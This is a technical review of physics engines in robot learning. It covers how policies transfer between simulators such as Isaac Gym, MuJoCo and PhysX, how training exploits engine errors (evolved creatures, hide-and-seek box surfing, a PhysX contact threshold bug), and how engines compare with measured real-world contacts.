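In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a policy for the Unitree B1, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. They trained the policy in Isaac Gym and ran it in MuJoCo with the arm held low, at mid-height or high. For each arm position, the robot followed the same 23-second sequence of walking and turning commands.

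In Isaac Gym, lowering the arm made the robot swing in yaw (rotation about the vertical axis). When the robot was supposed to stand still, its typical yaw error was 0.30 radians per second with the arm low and 0.05 with the arm in the other positions. The swinging disappeared in MuJoCo, an engine the policy had never trained in, but the robot's feet slid while it was standing.

Liu and colleagues then raised MuJoCo's impratio setting from 1 to 100, which makes friction stiffer without changing the friction coefficient. The drift almost vanished, but the average velocity errors hardly changed. With the arm low, the forward error went from 0.113 to 0.118 metres per second and the yaw error from 0.123 to 0.120 radians per second. A score based on velocity can fail to reveal slow sliding, because a foot that creeps at 2 millimetres per second is visibly out of place after a minute but adds almost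 nothing to an error of 0.1 metres per second.

The researchers attribute the improvement to unrealistically high resistance to sliding, not to a more robust policy. They are right that the policy didn't become more robust, since it hadn't changed. But the higher setting may not be less realistic, because the creep it reduces is itself a side effect of MuJoCo's soft contact. Only measurements of the real feet could show which setting is more realistic.

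On the real robot, the policy was stable with the arm low and didn't keep swinging as it had in Isaac Gym. The body shook when the arm was high, although neither engine had shown unusual yaw errors in that position. Liu and colleagues compare this shaking to the swinging in Isaac Gym, but the swinging occurred with the arm low.

They blame the swinging on the rigid contact forces in PhysX, the engine inside Isaac Gym. They may be right, but they had also rebuilt the robot model for MuJoCo and connected it to different control software, which ran 500 times a second while the physics ran at 200. The evidence about the drift is stronger because they changed only one setting within one engine.

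### When the same armature value fails

D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (*SKooP*, 2026) trained a small four-legged robot, Cyberdog 2, to stand on its hind legs and follow commands to move and turn. Their training method, also called SKooP, uses the robot's left-right symmetry and a learned prediction of its motion. They trained the policy in Isaac Gym with its default armature of zero. The policy failed in MuJoCo with an armature of zero, but none of the reported runs failed with 0.005 kg·m², the default in their MuJoCo tests.

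The policy thus failed with the armature value from its training and succeeded with a different one. D'Elia and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible cause is numerical. Suppose an engine calculates a joint's damping torque from its velocity at the start of each time step. If nothing else acts on the joint, each step multiplies the velocity by

1 − kd × time step / inertia

With a kd of 0.5, a step of 2 milliseconds and an inertia of 0.0004 kg·m², each step multiplies the joint's velocity by −1.5, so the joint reverses direction and moves 50% faster each time. Adding an armature of 0.005 kg·m² changes the factor to 0.81, and the joint slows down normally. An engine that calculates damping differently might simulate the joint stably without the armature, so the same parameters can produce very different behavior in two engines.

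Even when the policy didn't fail, it turned less accurately in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym. With a friction coefficient of 1, its typical yaw error was 0.41 radians per second in Isaac Gym and 0.71 in MuJoCo, although its error in linear velocity was slightly lower in MuJoCo. Two of the reported conditions have the same stated settings, so the difference between their results gives a rough indication of chance variation. Their typical yaw errors in Isaac Gym were 0.41 and 0.48 radians per second, both well below the 0.71 in MuJoCo, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the engines.

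D'Elia and colleagues conclude that their policies transfer between simulators and describe MuJoCo as the more accurate of the two. They tested this robot only in simulation, so the higher yaw error could reflect a weakness in the policy, in MuJoCo, or in how they set up the robot in MuJoCo.

### Training in several engines at once

Training a policy in several engines might keep it from picking up the quirks of any one of them. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to train policies this way for the Unitree G1 humanoid. They use the term "simulator inductive bias" for the modeling assumptions that determine how a simulator gets from one state to the next. Randomizing a simulator's parameters does not change these assumptions.

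PolySim runs copies of the robot in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time and trains one policy on all the results. A program called the router makes the engines as similar as it can. It translates friction, contact settings, motor gains, gravity and time steps into each engine's own options, converts angles to radians, and scales the policy's actions to the joint limits. The remaining differences between the engines give the policy varied physics to train on.

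The team trained policies to imitate 14 recorded human movements and then tested them in MuJoCo, which they had kept out of training. They left out parameter randomization so that it wouldn't affect the comparison. An attempt failed if the average error in the positions of the body parts exceeded half a metre at any moment. The success rates in percent were:

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
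|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100.0 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100.0 | 12.1 |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

Training in all three engines, rather than in Isaac Sim, raised the success rate in MuJoCo from 3.6% to 56.4%. The abstract of *PolySim* reports this as an improvement of 52.8%, which is the difference in percentage points.

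But Isaac Sim was the weakest of the three baselines, and the gain over training in Isaac Gym alone is only 6.4 points. All the published rates are multiples of 1/140, which suggests ten attempts at each of the 14 movements. If so, 6.4 points is nine extra successes, which could all come from a single movement that went from almost always failing to always succeeding.

Lei and colleagues also report that training in a combination of engines achieves more than the sum of the engines' separate results. When tested in Isaac Gym, the policy trained in both Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded in 40.0% of attempts, while the rates for the policies trained in just one of the two add up to 18.6%. In MuJoCo, the policy trained in both succeeded in 10.0% of attempts, a lower rate than the policy trained only in Genesis.

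Training in one engine after another worked worse than training in all of them together. Policies partly forgot what they had learned in the earlier engines, and training in three engines in sequence sometimes worked worse than training in two. Training in all three at once took only slightly longer than training in Genesis, the slowest engine, alone. One iteration took 5.0 seconds with all three and 4.7 with Genesis, though Isaac Gym needed at most 2.1.

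The evidence that training in several engines works better than randomizing parameters comes from one movement, which the team calls Kobe. Policies trained with randomized parameters in either Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo. Training in both engines without randomization also gave 10%, though with smaller tracking errors. Adding Genesis raised the success rate to 100%, but one movement isn't enough to tell how often a third engine would help this much.

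The team also ran policies on a real G1 and reports that all of them transferred zero-shot. The trials don't show whether using several engines helped, because the team also randomized parameters during training, gives no measurements from the robot, and didn't compare these policies with any trained in a single engine.

### What the PolySim theorem assumes

Lei and colleagues support their method with a theorem. It begins with a limit on how badly an engine can misjudge a policy:

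gap ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × L × Δ

The gap is the largest difference any policy has between its total reward in the engine and in reality. Δ is the engine's largest single-step error, measured as the distance between its next state and the real one. L is the most that a one-unit change in the state can alter future reward. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The formula adds up the errors of all steps. One wrong step can change the future reward by at most L × Δ. Discounting multiplies the effect of the first error by γ, the second by γ² and so on. The sum γ + γ² + γ³ + … equals γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99, so the total change is at most 99 × L × Δ.

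For a walking robot, the limit can be higher than any possible gap. Suppose the robot earns at most one point per step, which gives a discounted total of at most 100. If placing a foot one millimetre further out makes the robot fall immediately instead of walking on, L is close to 100 points per millimetre. With an engine error of one millimetre, the formula gives a limit of about 9,900 points, although the gap can't exceed 100. Contact often makes the outcome change this abruptly.

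The theorem then states that a mixture of engines has a gap no larger than the best single engine's. In the mixture, each next state comes from one of the engines, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. The proof assumes that some mixture has a smaller worst error than every single engine. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and the team didn't test it against real-world measurements.

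The picture they use to justify the assumption is misleading, because mixing engines doesn't average their predictions. The picture shows each engine as a corner of a shape, with reality closer to the inside of the shape than to any corner. Suppose a real box slides 10 centimetres, one engine predicts 9 and another predicts 11. The average is exactly right, but the mixture produces 9 half the time and 11 the other half, so the error is always 1 centimetre, the same as with either engine alone.

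More generally, if the same push always has the same result in reality, the mixture's distance from reality is the weighted average of the engines' distances, so in any one situation it can't be smaller than the best engine's. The assumption can still hold if different engines fail in different situations. Suppose one engine is exact on dry floors and 2 centimetres off on wet ones, and the other is the reverse. Each has a worst error of 2 centimetres, but an equal mixture is off by an average of 1 centimetre on either floor. If one engine is better everywhere, or if both fail on the same floor by the same amount, mixing doesn't help.

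Even if the assumption holds, it only lowers the upper limit on the gap, which doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. If the limit is 50 points for the mixture and 80 for a single engine, the actual gap could still be 40 points for the mixture and 10 for the single engine. The proof can rule this out only if some policy's gap comes arbitrarily close to the single engine's limit. Lei and colleagues assert that such policies exist but don't prove it for their robot or policies, and the example of the falling robot shows that every policy's gap can be far below the limit.

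The theorem also lets robots switch engines at every step, while PolySim trains each simulated robot in a single engine. The proof uses the best possible proportions for mixing the engines, which depend on each engine's unknown errors.

Jakobi's argument about implementation aspects is a better reason to expect training in several engines to help. A trick that works in only one of three engines gets no reward in the other two, so training favours behaviour that works in all of them. This argument doesn't require the mixture of engines to be close to reality, but training on the mixture doesn't protect against errors that all three share.

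### Differences besides the contact law

The engines' laws differ most on contact, but those differences don't explain the failed transfers in PolySim well. A shared contact method was a poor predictor of transfer, even though the router was meant to match the settings. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both used PhysX, yet policies trained in one succeeded in only 14% to 32% of attempts in the other. Genesis solves contacts the same way as MuJoCo, but policies trained in Genesis succeeded in only 12% of attempts in MuJoCo. Policies trained in Isaac Gym, which has a different kind of contact solver, succeeded in 50% of attempts in MuJoCo. The versions of PhysX may have differed, and the policies covered only 14 movements.

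Robot files are one source of differences between engines. LeggedGym-Ex's *Simulator API Reference*, the documentation of a training framework for legged robots, lists one file format for Genesis and another for Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab. If one file specifies the armature and the other omits it, the engine that loads the second file uses its own default, and the robot's joints differ between the two simulations.

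The same number can also mean different things in different engines. Suppose a foot has a friction coefficient of 1 and the floor has 0.5. If one engine uses the larger value for the contact and another uses the average, the foot can resist a sideways push of up to 100% of its load in the first engine and 75% in the second. The mismatch is usually easier to notice when an engine treats an angle in degrees as radians.

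Contact settings are especially hard to translate between engines. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, replayed recorded commands for a two-armed robot in MuJoCo, in Newton using MuJoCo's solver, and in PhysX. They had fitted the contact settings in MuJoCo, whose soft contact has no exact equivalent in PhysX. After they adapted the contact and damping settings in PhysX, three of the recorded tasks also worked there. The commands were fixed, so the robot couldn't react to a slipping object as a policy might. The result shows that a task can fail in an engine because of the settings, even when the engine's contact law can support the task.

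Researchers sometimes simplify the contact in the second engine to make a test work. In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), a policy trained in PhysX to grasp mugs by the handle kept working in Newton, but the researchers had replaced the finger pads and the handle with simpler collision shapes and used a standardized lift after the grasp. They say the test covers how the policy approaches the handle and makes contact. It can't show whether the policy would hold the mug under Newton's contact law with the original shapes.

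### Changing only the contact law

A controlled comparison would first match everything except contact between the two engines. Both would load the same masses, inertias, joint limits and armatures, and the same external code would calculate the motor torques. Researchers could then hang the robot in the air in both engines and apply the same torques. Without contact, the joint movements should agree more closely as the time step gets shorter. If they don't, the robot or motor models still differ between the engines.

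The researchers would next run simple contact tests. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a box should begin to slide freely when the slope reaches about 26.6 degrees. They would also compare how deep the box sinks and how fast it creeps on a gentler slope. Once they know the remaining differences, they could change only the contact law, train policies under each version, and test every policy under every version. These tests should record foot slip and contact forces as well as reward.

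Le Lidec and colleagues came close to this design in a walking experiment on Solo-12, a 12-joint robot, because they changed only the contact model and its solver. The models gave similar speeds on flat ground, where the friction coefficient was 0.9 and the feet mostly stuck. On slippery bumps of about 10 centimetres, where the coefficient was 0.3, the speeds under the convex model and RaiSim's rule differed clearly from the speed under the full problem.

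Even this experiment didn't isolate the contact law completely. On the rough terrain, the solver for the full problem sometimes reached its iteration limit before finding a solution, so part of the difference may be numerical. The experiment also used a planning controller rather than a learned policy.

An experiment with learned policies would also need repeated training runs. *PhySA* (2026) presents a reward design for humanoid walking that reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% in one MuJoCo training run, but by an average of only 2.2% over three runs in an Isaac simulator. Three further runs in MuJoCo gave an average reduction of 7.2%, and neither average differed reliably from zero. Most of the apparent effect of changing engines came from relying on a single MuJoCo run.

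## How do engine errors get into learned behaviour and test scores?

A policy that works in one engine and fails in another may depend on an error in the first. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training keeps whatever behaviour scores best in simulation. An error that raises a behaviour's score therefore makes training more likely to keep that behaviour.

### Why the best score is too good

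The score of a behaviour in simulation has two parts:

simulated value = real value + error

A behaviour's reward in simulation is the reward it would earn on the real robot plus an error from the engine, which can be positive or negative. Even if these errors average zero across all behaviours, the expected error is not zero for the behaviour that training selects.

Suppose 1,000 candidate policies would each score 50 points on the real robot, and the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The policy that scores highest in simulation is the one with the largest positive error, which is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. That policy scores about 66 on average in simulation but 50 on the robot. The gap would average about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates and about 4.9 with a million.

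Candidates usually differ in real quality too. If the real values also have a standard deviation of 5, the top candidate out of 1,000 scores about 23 points above the average in simulation, and half of that lead is error. Choosing by simulated score still finds a better policy than choosing at random, but the score overstates its advantage.

Reinforcement learning changes one policy in small steps rather than drawing policies independently. Similar policies share most of their errors, so the figure of 3.2 doesn't apply directly. Small steps may never reach an error that only a very different policy would trigger. But if every step in some direction raises the score, training can reach behaviour more extreme than a thousand random draws would produce. Running more episodes doesn't solve the problem, because it averages out lucky starting positions but not an error that the engine repeats every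 time the same situation occurs.

Training also selects against behaviour that performs worse in simulation than it would on the robot. If a good grasp slips in simulation because of a bad contact setting, training replaces it with a grasp that may be worse on the robot.

### Creatures with free energy

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims used artificial evolution to design both the bodies of simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, and the networks that controlled them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two flaws that his creatures exploited.

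The first error was in the numerical integration. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at impossible speeds. The simulator used a simple Euler method, which in its textbook form moves each body with the velocity it had at the start of the step. With a 1-millisecond step, a frictionless weight on a spring gains about 4% in energy per second if it swings once a second. If it swings ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold per second. An error that is small in ordinary movement can therefore propel a creature that moves fast enough. Many engines now avoid this steady growth in energy by moving bodies with their updated velocity.

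The second flaw was in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way. Sims patched both flaws, and evolution then produced creatures that moved without breaking the laws of physics. He warned that bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

Some of Sims's other surprises did not come from engine errors. When he rewarded speed over the ground, evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Tall, rigid objects also fall over in the real world, so the fault was in the reward. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before the program began to measure its speed.

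Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with very few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision at the next step. When the simulator pushed these cells back out, it added energy that made the robots vibrate across the floor. The team raised the minimum robot size, added damping at the ground and changed how the simulator set its time step.

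Flaws in other programs produced similar results:

| Simulation | Behaviour | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Feldt's aircraft brake (1997) | The controller braked with enormous force and got a perfect score | The number overflowed, so the program sometimes recorded the force as zero |
| The video game NERO | Robots wiggled their way up vertical walls | A bug in the Torque game engine |
| Punch's search for low-energy carbon structures | All the atoms ended up at the same point | The energy model didn't rule this out |

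The NERO team fixed the bug, and its robots went back to walking around walls. But fixing one error leaves the search free to exploit whichever remaining error raises the score most. When Punch's collaborators patched their model, the next search found another impossible structure, and they gave up.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and published 32 from 90 submissions. The collection shows that exploits occur in very different kinds of software, but it can't show how common they are.

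### Surfing on boxes

Reinforcement learning produced similar exploits in a game of hide-and-seek. For *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used MuJoCo to train two teams of simulated agents. The hiders earned a point while they all stayed out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite score. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place.

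The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after about 380 million games, seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

A person standing on a box can't drag it across a floor by pulling on it, because their feet push it backwards as hard as their arms pull it forwards. In the game, the move command applied an outside force to the agent even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent that grabbed the box beneath it could move both itself and the box. This error came from how the researchers modeled the agents' movement, not from MuJoCo's contact law. The hiders learned to prevent it by locking every box before building their shelter.

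Other exploits did involve contact. The news site Inverse reported that hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. Packt Hub, a technology site, reported that seekers launched themselves upward by running up a ramp against a wall at the right angle.

Baker and colleagues subtracted 10 points when an agent went too far outside the play area, which discouraged one way of escaping the game. They left the general problem of preventing unwanted exploits to future research. OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit the environment or the physics engine.

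### Limiting the false contacts a robot can use

Engine errors can be patched after they appear if someone can see their effects, such as a simulated creature flying. But a robot trained with slightly wrong friction may look normal until it runs on hardware. Two robot projects from 2026 therefore used real-world contacts to correct the simulation before or during training.

*ConCent* (2026) starts with one demonstration on a real robot. The system first adjusts the simulated contact shapes until the simulated object moves as it did in the demonstration. It then replays the demonstration in the simulator and records which contacts occur and in what order. Reinforcement learning uses this sequence as a reference to keep the policy from exploiting contacts that never occur in reality. This may also keep the policy from learning a different sequence that would work on the real robot.

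In *CLASH*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced MuJoCo's collision calculation with a neural network. They first trained the network on many simulated MuJoCo collisions, so that it reproduced the engine's behaviour for different contact parameters. They then used as few as ten real collisions to estimate those parameters and slightly correct the network. On a real robot, policies trained by reinforcement learning in the corrected simulator succeeded twice as often at a task requiring several pushes in a row as policies trained with MuJoCo's own collision calculation. The improvement shows that MuJoCo's collision errors affected performance on this task, but not whether the original policies exploited those errors or merely learned from inaccurate motion.

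### When the engine undoes a correct placement

An engine error can also make a good policy fail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare policies by success rate. Most of its experiments used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark that runs on SAPIEN and PhysX with a physics step of 4 milliseconds.

In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA put a 10-gram can into a basket and let go. The can was drifting at 0.2 metres per second, and one physics step later it was moving at 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. It had gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift it about 24 metres. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

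Zhou and colleagues define a contact artifact as motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot's push nor gravity explains. Their program, SimuGuard, records every physics step and looks for objects that suddenly speed up after a contact. It discards an event if a fall could explain the speed, or if the robot was pushing something that carried the object along.

SimuGuard can also repeat an episode exactly by rebuilding the scene and applying the recorded motor commands from the start, so the team could change one setting shortly before an artifact and see whether the outcome changed.

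A test of LingBot-VA, which predicts future video together with its actions, covered all 50 RoboTwin tasks. Artifacts were concentrated in five tasks that involve placing objects in baskets or stacking bowls. Of the 44 failures on these tasks, 40 contained an artifact, compared with 12 of the 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. HyVLA, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions, failed 10 times on the same five tasks, and 6 of those failures contained an artifact.

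RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, even though the script receives the objects' exact positions. RoboTwin runs a demonstration before testing a policy and skips any starting scene in which the demonstration fails, so the error also affected which scenes the benchmark used. On the can task it skipped 22 scenes. Artifacts occurred in 16 of the 22 failed demonstrations, and 13 of those 16 succeeded when the team limited how fast PhysX could separate overlapping bodies.

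### How a threshold throws a can

PhysX represents the can and the basket as collections of small convex pieces. It finds the distance between two pieces with GJK, a standard algorithm that repeatedly builds simple shapes, such as triangles, and narrows them down to the closest points. PhysX discards any triangle whose corners lie almost on one line, because it can cause numerical problems.

Version 5.3.1 discards a triangle if

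(2 × area)² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. The right-hand side is about 0.00000012. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres is nowhere near a line, but twice its area is 0.000324 square metres, and the square of that is about 0.000000105. PhysX discards it anyway, because the threshold is fixed and takes no account of the triangle's shape. Pieces of a thin basket wall are small enough to be affected.

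Without the triangle, the search can stop early and return points that are not the closest. PhysX may then choose a face on the wrong side of the wall piece. It adds the gap between the objects to the piece's thickness and treats the sum as the overlap depth. In the traced episodes of the can task, the two pieces were typically 15 millimetres apart when the step began. Across all 99 artifacts on that task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres.

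PhysX then pushes the objects apart. Removing 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of

0.0215 / 0.004 = 5.4 metres per second

The median change in the can's velocity was 4.36 metres per second, close to this estimate.

PhysX 5.4.0 already uses a much smaller threshold, 2⁻⁴⁶. It discards a right triangle with two equal sides only if those sides are shorter than about 0.35 millimetres. But SAPIEN still included version 5.3.1, so RoboTwin's users inherited the old threshold.

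The team ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the positions from 20 false contacts and 4 real ones. With the old threshold, the code reproduced all 24 contacts, and with the new one it reproduced only the 4 real ones. In the simulator, changing only this threshold reduced the number of scripted can demonstrations with an artifact from 18 to 1, out of 60 starting scenes. Together, these results are strong evidence that the old threshold caused the artifacts.

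### How quickly engines remove an overlap

A false overlap does little damage if the engine removes it slowly. In a stress test without a robot, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, nearly all of them with a real overlap, and released it. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and travelled at least 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Typical exit speed |
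|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, contact time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

MuJoCo's soft contact typically spread the correction over 39 milliseconds, while PhysX's hard contact took less than one step. Shortening MuJoCo's time constant from 20 to 8 milliseconds raised the share of thrown cans from 5% to 42%, so the result depends on the settings as well as the engine. Adding solver iterations normally improves accuracy, but in PhysX it nearly doubled the exit speed because the solver enforced the separation more thoroughly.

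The test compares how the engines respond to an overlap, not how often they report a false one. MuJoCo can also report false overlaps. In an episode of another benchmark, LIBERO, it gave a depth of 243 millimetres for a contact between a mug and part of a microwave, although its separate distance calculation gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug shot out of the gripper at 1.57 metres per second. Such artifacts were rare, appearing in 2 of 400 episodes on LIBERO and 5 of 300 on RoboCasa, which also uses MuJoCo.

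### Which score to trust

An artifact in a failed episode doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Zhou and colleagues repeated each affected episode with the same motor commands, but limited the thrown object's separation speed to 1 metre per second for 0.3 seconds around the artifact. Of LingBot-VA's 40 affected failures, 21 became successes. But 10 of its 19 affected successes became failures, some because the artifact had originally thrown a can that landed back in the basket. LingBot-VA's success rate on the five tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%, much less than if all 40 affected failures had become successes.

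These replays are limited because the recorded commands can't respond to the changed motion. Leaving out every affected episode gives 98.0%, but that assumes the remaining episodes are as difficult as the excluded ones. Applying the same limit to 133 comparison episodes without an artifact changed no outcomes, which suggests the brief change is otherwise harmless.

Keeping the limit on for the whole episode was not harmless:

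| Task | LingBot-VA, released | LingBot-VA, limit on | HyVLA, released | HyVLA, limit on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can in basket | 67 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Stack three bowls | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Stack two bowls | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Bread in basket | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Object in basket | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 10 of 22 |

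The limit helped with cans and bowls but nearly halved LingBot-VA's success in placing other objects in a basket. It slows the separation of all overlapping bodies, including those that really touch, so it changes the task as well as the error.

Correcting the threshold is the better repair. In new episodes on the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts with the smaller threshold and 89 of 100 with the old one. The number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, the success rate hardly changed, from 721 of 780 attempts to 719.

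Chance may explain part of the gain from 89 to 98. Of the 83 starting scenes the two versions shared, 8 led to success only with the new threshold and 2 only with the old one. The larger test of HyVLA is more convincing because successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300, and episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1.

The repair also affects comparisons between policies. Zhou and colleagues tested five policies in both versions of the engine and on a real two-armed robot. HyVLA ranked first in the old engine but fourth on the robot. With the new threshold, the simulated ranking matched the real one, except for a tie at the top.

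That match is fragile. In this comparison, HyVLA succeeded in 94 of 100 simulated attempts and LingBot-VLA, a different model from LingBot-VA, in 95. On the robot, they succeeded in 20 and 21 of 30. HyVLA's larger total of 290 out of 300 would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA in simulation, and the simulated and real rankings would no longer agree. The experiment supports the claim that the old threshold distorted the ranking, but a comparison of five models with such small differences can't establish that the repaired engine predicts real performance.

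On other benchmarks, the corrections were mostly small. After human review, the scores of two policies on RoboLab, which uses PhysX, rose from 28.1% to 28.5% and from 8.8% to 9.1%. The review was necessary because only about a quarter of the events SimuGuard flagged on RoboLab were real artifacts. A policy that seldom reaches the basket makes few correct placements that an engine error could turn into failures.

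### If the error occurs during training

Zhou and colleagues tested finished policies, so their results don't show how the false contact would affect a policy trained with it. Training could favour a worse method. For example, if lowering a can beside the basket wall always works on a real robot, the engine might still throw the can out in 20% of attempts. If dropping the can from above works 85% of the time both on the robot and in the engine, training would favour dropping it, even though this fails more often on the robot. The policy's score in the same engine would then appear to confirm that dropping was the better method.

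Training could also reward the artifact itself. In LingBot-VA's lucky successes, the can was thrown but still ended up in the right place. A policy could exploit this only if it could control where the can lands.

The smaller threshold might not protect large training runs, which usually use PhysX on a graphics processor. On RoboDojo, a benchmark that runs PhysX this way, Zhou and colleagues found false contacts with a different cause, which they haven't fully traced. In two events they examined closely, switching the calculation to the main processor removed the false contact.

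A direct test would be to train the same policy several times with each threshold, then run all the policies in the repaired engine and on a real robot. If those trained with the old threshold avoided thin walls or released objects from higher up, the engine's error would have become part of the learned behaviour.

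## Do engines match measured contact, and do learned simulators do better?

A can that leaves a basket at 22 metres per second is plainly an engine error, but an ordinary simulated bounce or slide is harder to judge because it looks plausible even when a real object would move differently. Researchers have therefore recorded real contacts by tossing cubes, dropping plastic shapes and pushing objects across tables. They have also used recorded motion to correct engines or replace them with learned simulators, neural networks trained to predict what happens next.

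### Tossed cubes and a jumping robot

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 with a tilt test. For each engine, they then used a program to search for the friction, stiffness and damping that minimized the average error in the cube's position and orientation.

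| Engine | Fitted friction coefficient | Average position error | Average rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 1.4 cm | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 2.5 cm | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 1.5 cm | 16.5° |

The fitted coefficients differ by a factor of 3.6 for the same cube and table. An engine's best value partly compensates for other errors in its contact model, so it can't simply be copied into another engine and needn't be close to the measured value. Randomizing friction by 20% around the tilt-test result would give a range of 0.144 to 0.216, which contains none of the three fitted coefficients.

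Some errors remained whatever values the search tried. Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce. The real cube hardly bounced either, but a small rebound can decide which face it lands on, and the simulated cube sometimes slid where the real one tipped over. In MuJoCo, contacts lasted longer and removed energy more slowly, so the cube sank deeper and bounced too much. Acosta and colleagues could correct this for a single toss, but no setting they tried improved the average over all tosses. All three engines did badly on certain tosses, often when an edge or corner struck the table while sliding.

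The team also recorded 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, and simulated the 50 milliseconds around each landing in Drake and MuJoCo. They applied the torques measured at the real motors, so errors in a motor model couldn't affect the result. Both engines reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis well, including how quickly the landing slowed it. MuJoCo's overall error was about a fifth lower than Drake's, but the MuJoCo model of Cassie included connecting rods that the Drake model replaced with springs and added masses.

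The simulation matched worst when the rear of the feet landed first. The simulated robot then twisted more than the real one, whatever the contact parameters. The team suspects that the real foot resists twisting because it touches the ground over an area, while the simulated foot touched at points that couldn't resist it. If so, the remedy is to change the structure of the contact model, for example with MuJoCo's option for friction against twisting, rather than to tune stiffness or damping.

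Acosta and colleagues conclude that the engines capture the main motion and that many parameter values work about equally well, so extensive fitting is unnecessary. This is true of stiffness above a certain level, but not of friction, which strongly affected the cube's error. Cassie's error didn't depend strongly on friction, but its feet hardly slipped in the recordings, so those landings barely test the friction setting. The team also considered Isaac Gym, but it matched the data poorly, and at the time users couldn't change its contact softness to improve the match.

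### Impacts that no friction coefficient explains

An earlier study also found low and scattered friction values. In *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) used a robot to drop a flat plastic object 2,000 times between two lubricated sheets of glass, which kept its motion in a vertical plane. They discarded recordings with tracking errors and tested six contact models on the remaining 1,718 drops.

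All six models treat a collision as instantaneous, so the object's velocity jumps:

velocity after = velocity before + M⁻¹ Jᵀ P

M and J are the inertia and the Jacobian from the equation of motion. P is the impulse, the contact force added up over the collision. Mechanics requires only that the surface doesn't pull, that the bodies don't pass through each other, and that the collision adds no energy. More than one impulse meets these conditions, and each model selects one using a friction coefficient and a coefficient of restitution, which controls the bounce.

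When the team fitted these numbers to 120 impacts, the friction coefficient came out between 0.06 and 0.12, depending on the model. A slow test on a slope had given 0.3 for the same materials, but using 0.3 made the impact predictions much worse. The team thinks the fitted coefficient was making up for deformation and vibration that the models leave out. The fitting procedure could also explain part of the difference. If an impact stops the sliding completely, every coefficient above some limit gives the same prediction, and the procedure returns the lowest. This can't explain the whole difference, because 0.3 would then have predicted the impacts just as well.

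Even when each model could use a new pair of numbers for every drop, it could reproduce only 36% to 46% of the measured impulses. Some of the misses may have been small, because measurement noise can push an impulse just outside what a model allows. But the models systematically missed collisions in which the contact point reversed its sideways motion, as it can when a spinning rubber ball bounces. In these models, friction can stop a sliding point but can't drive it backwards, so no coefficient produces the reversal.

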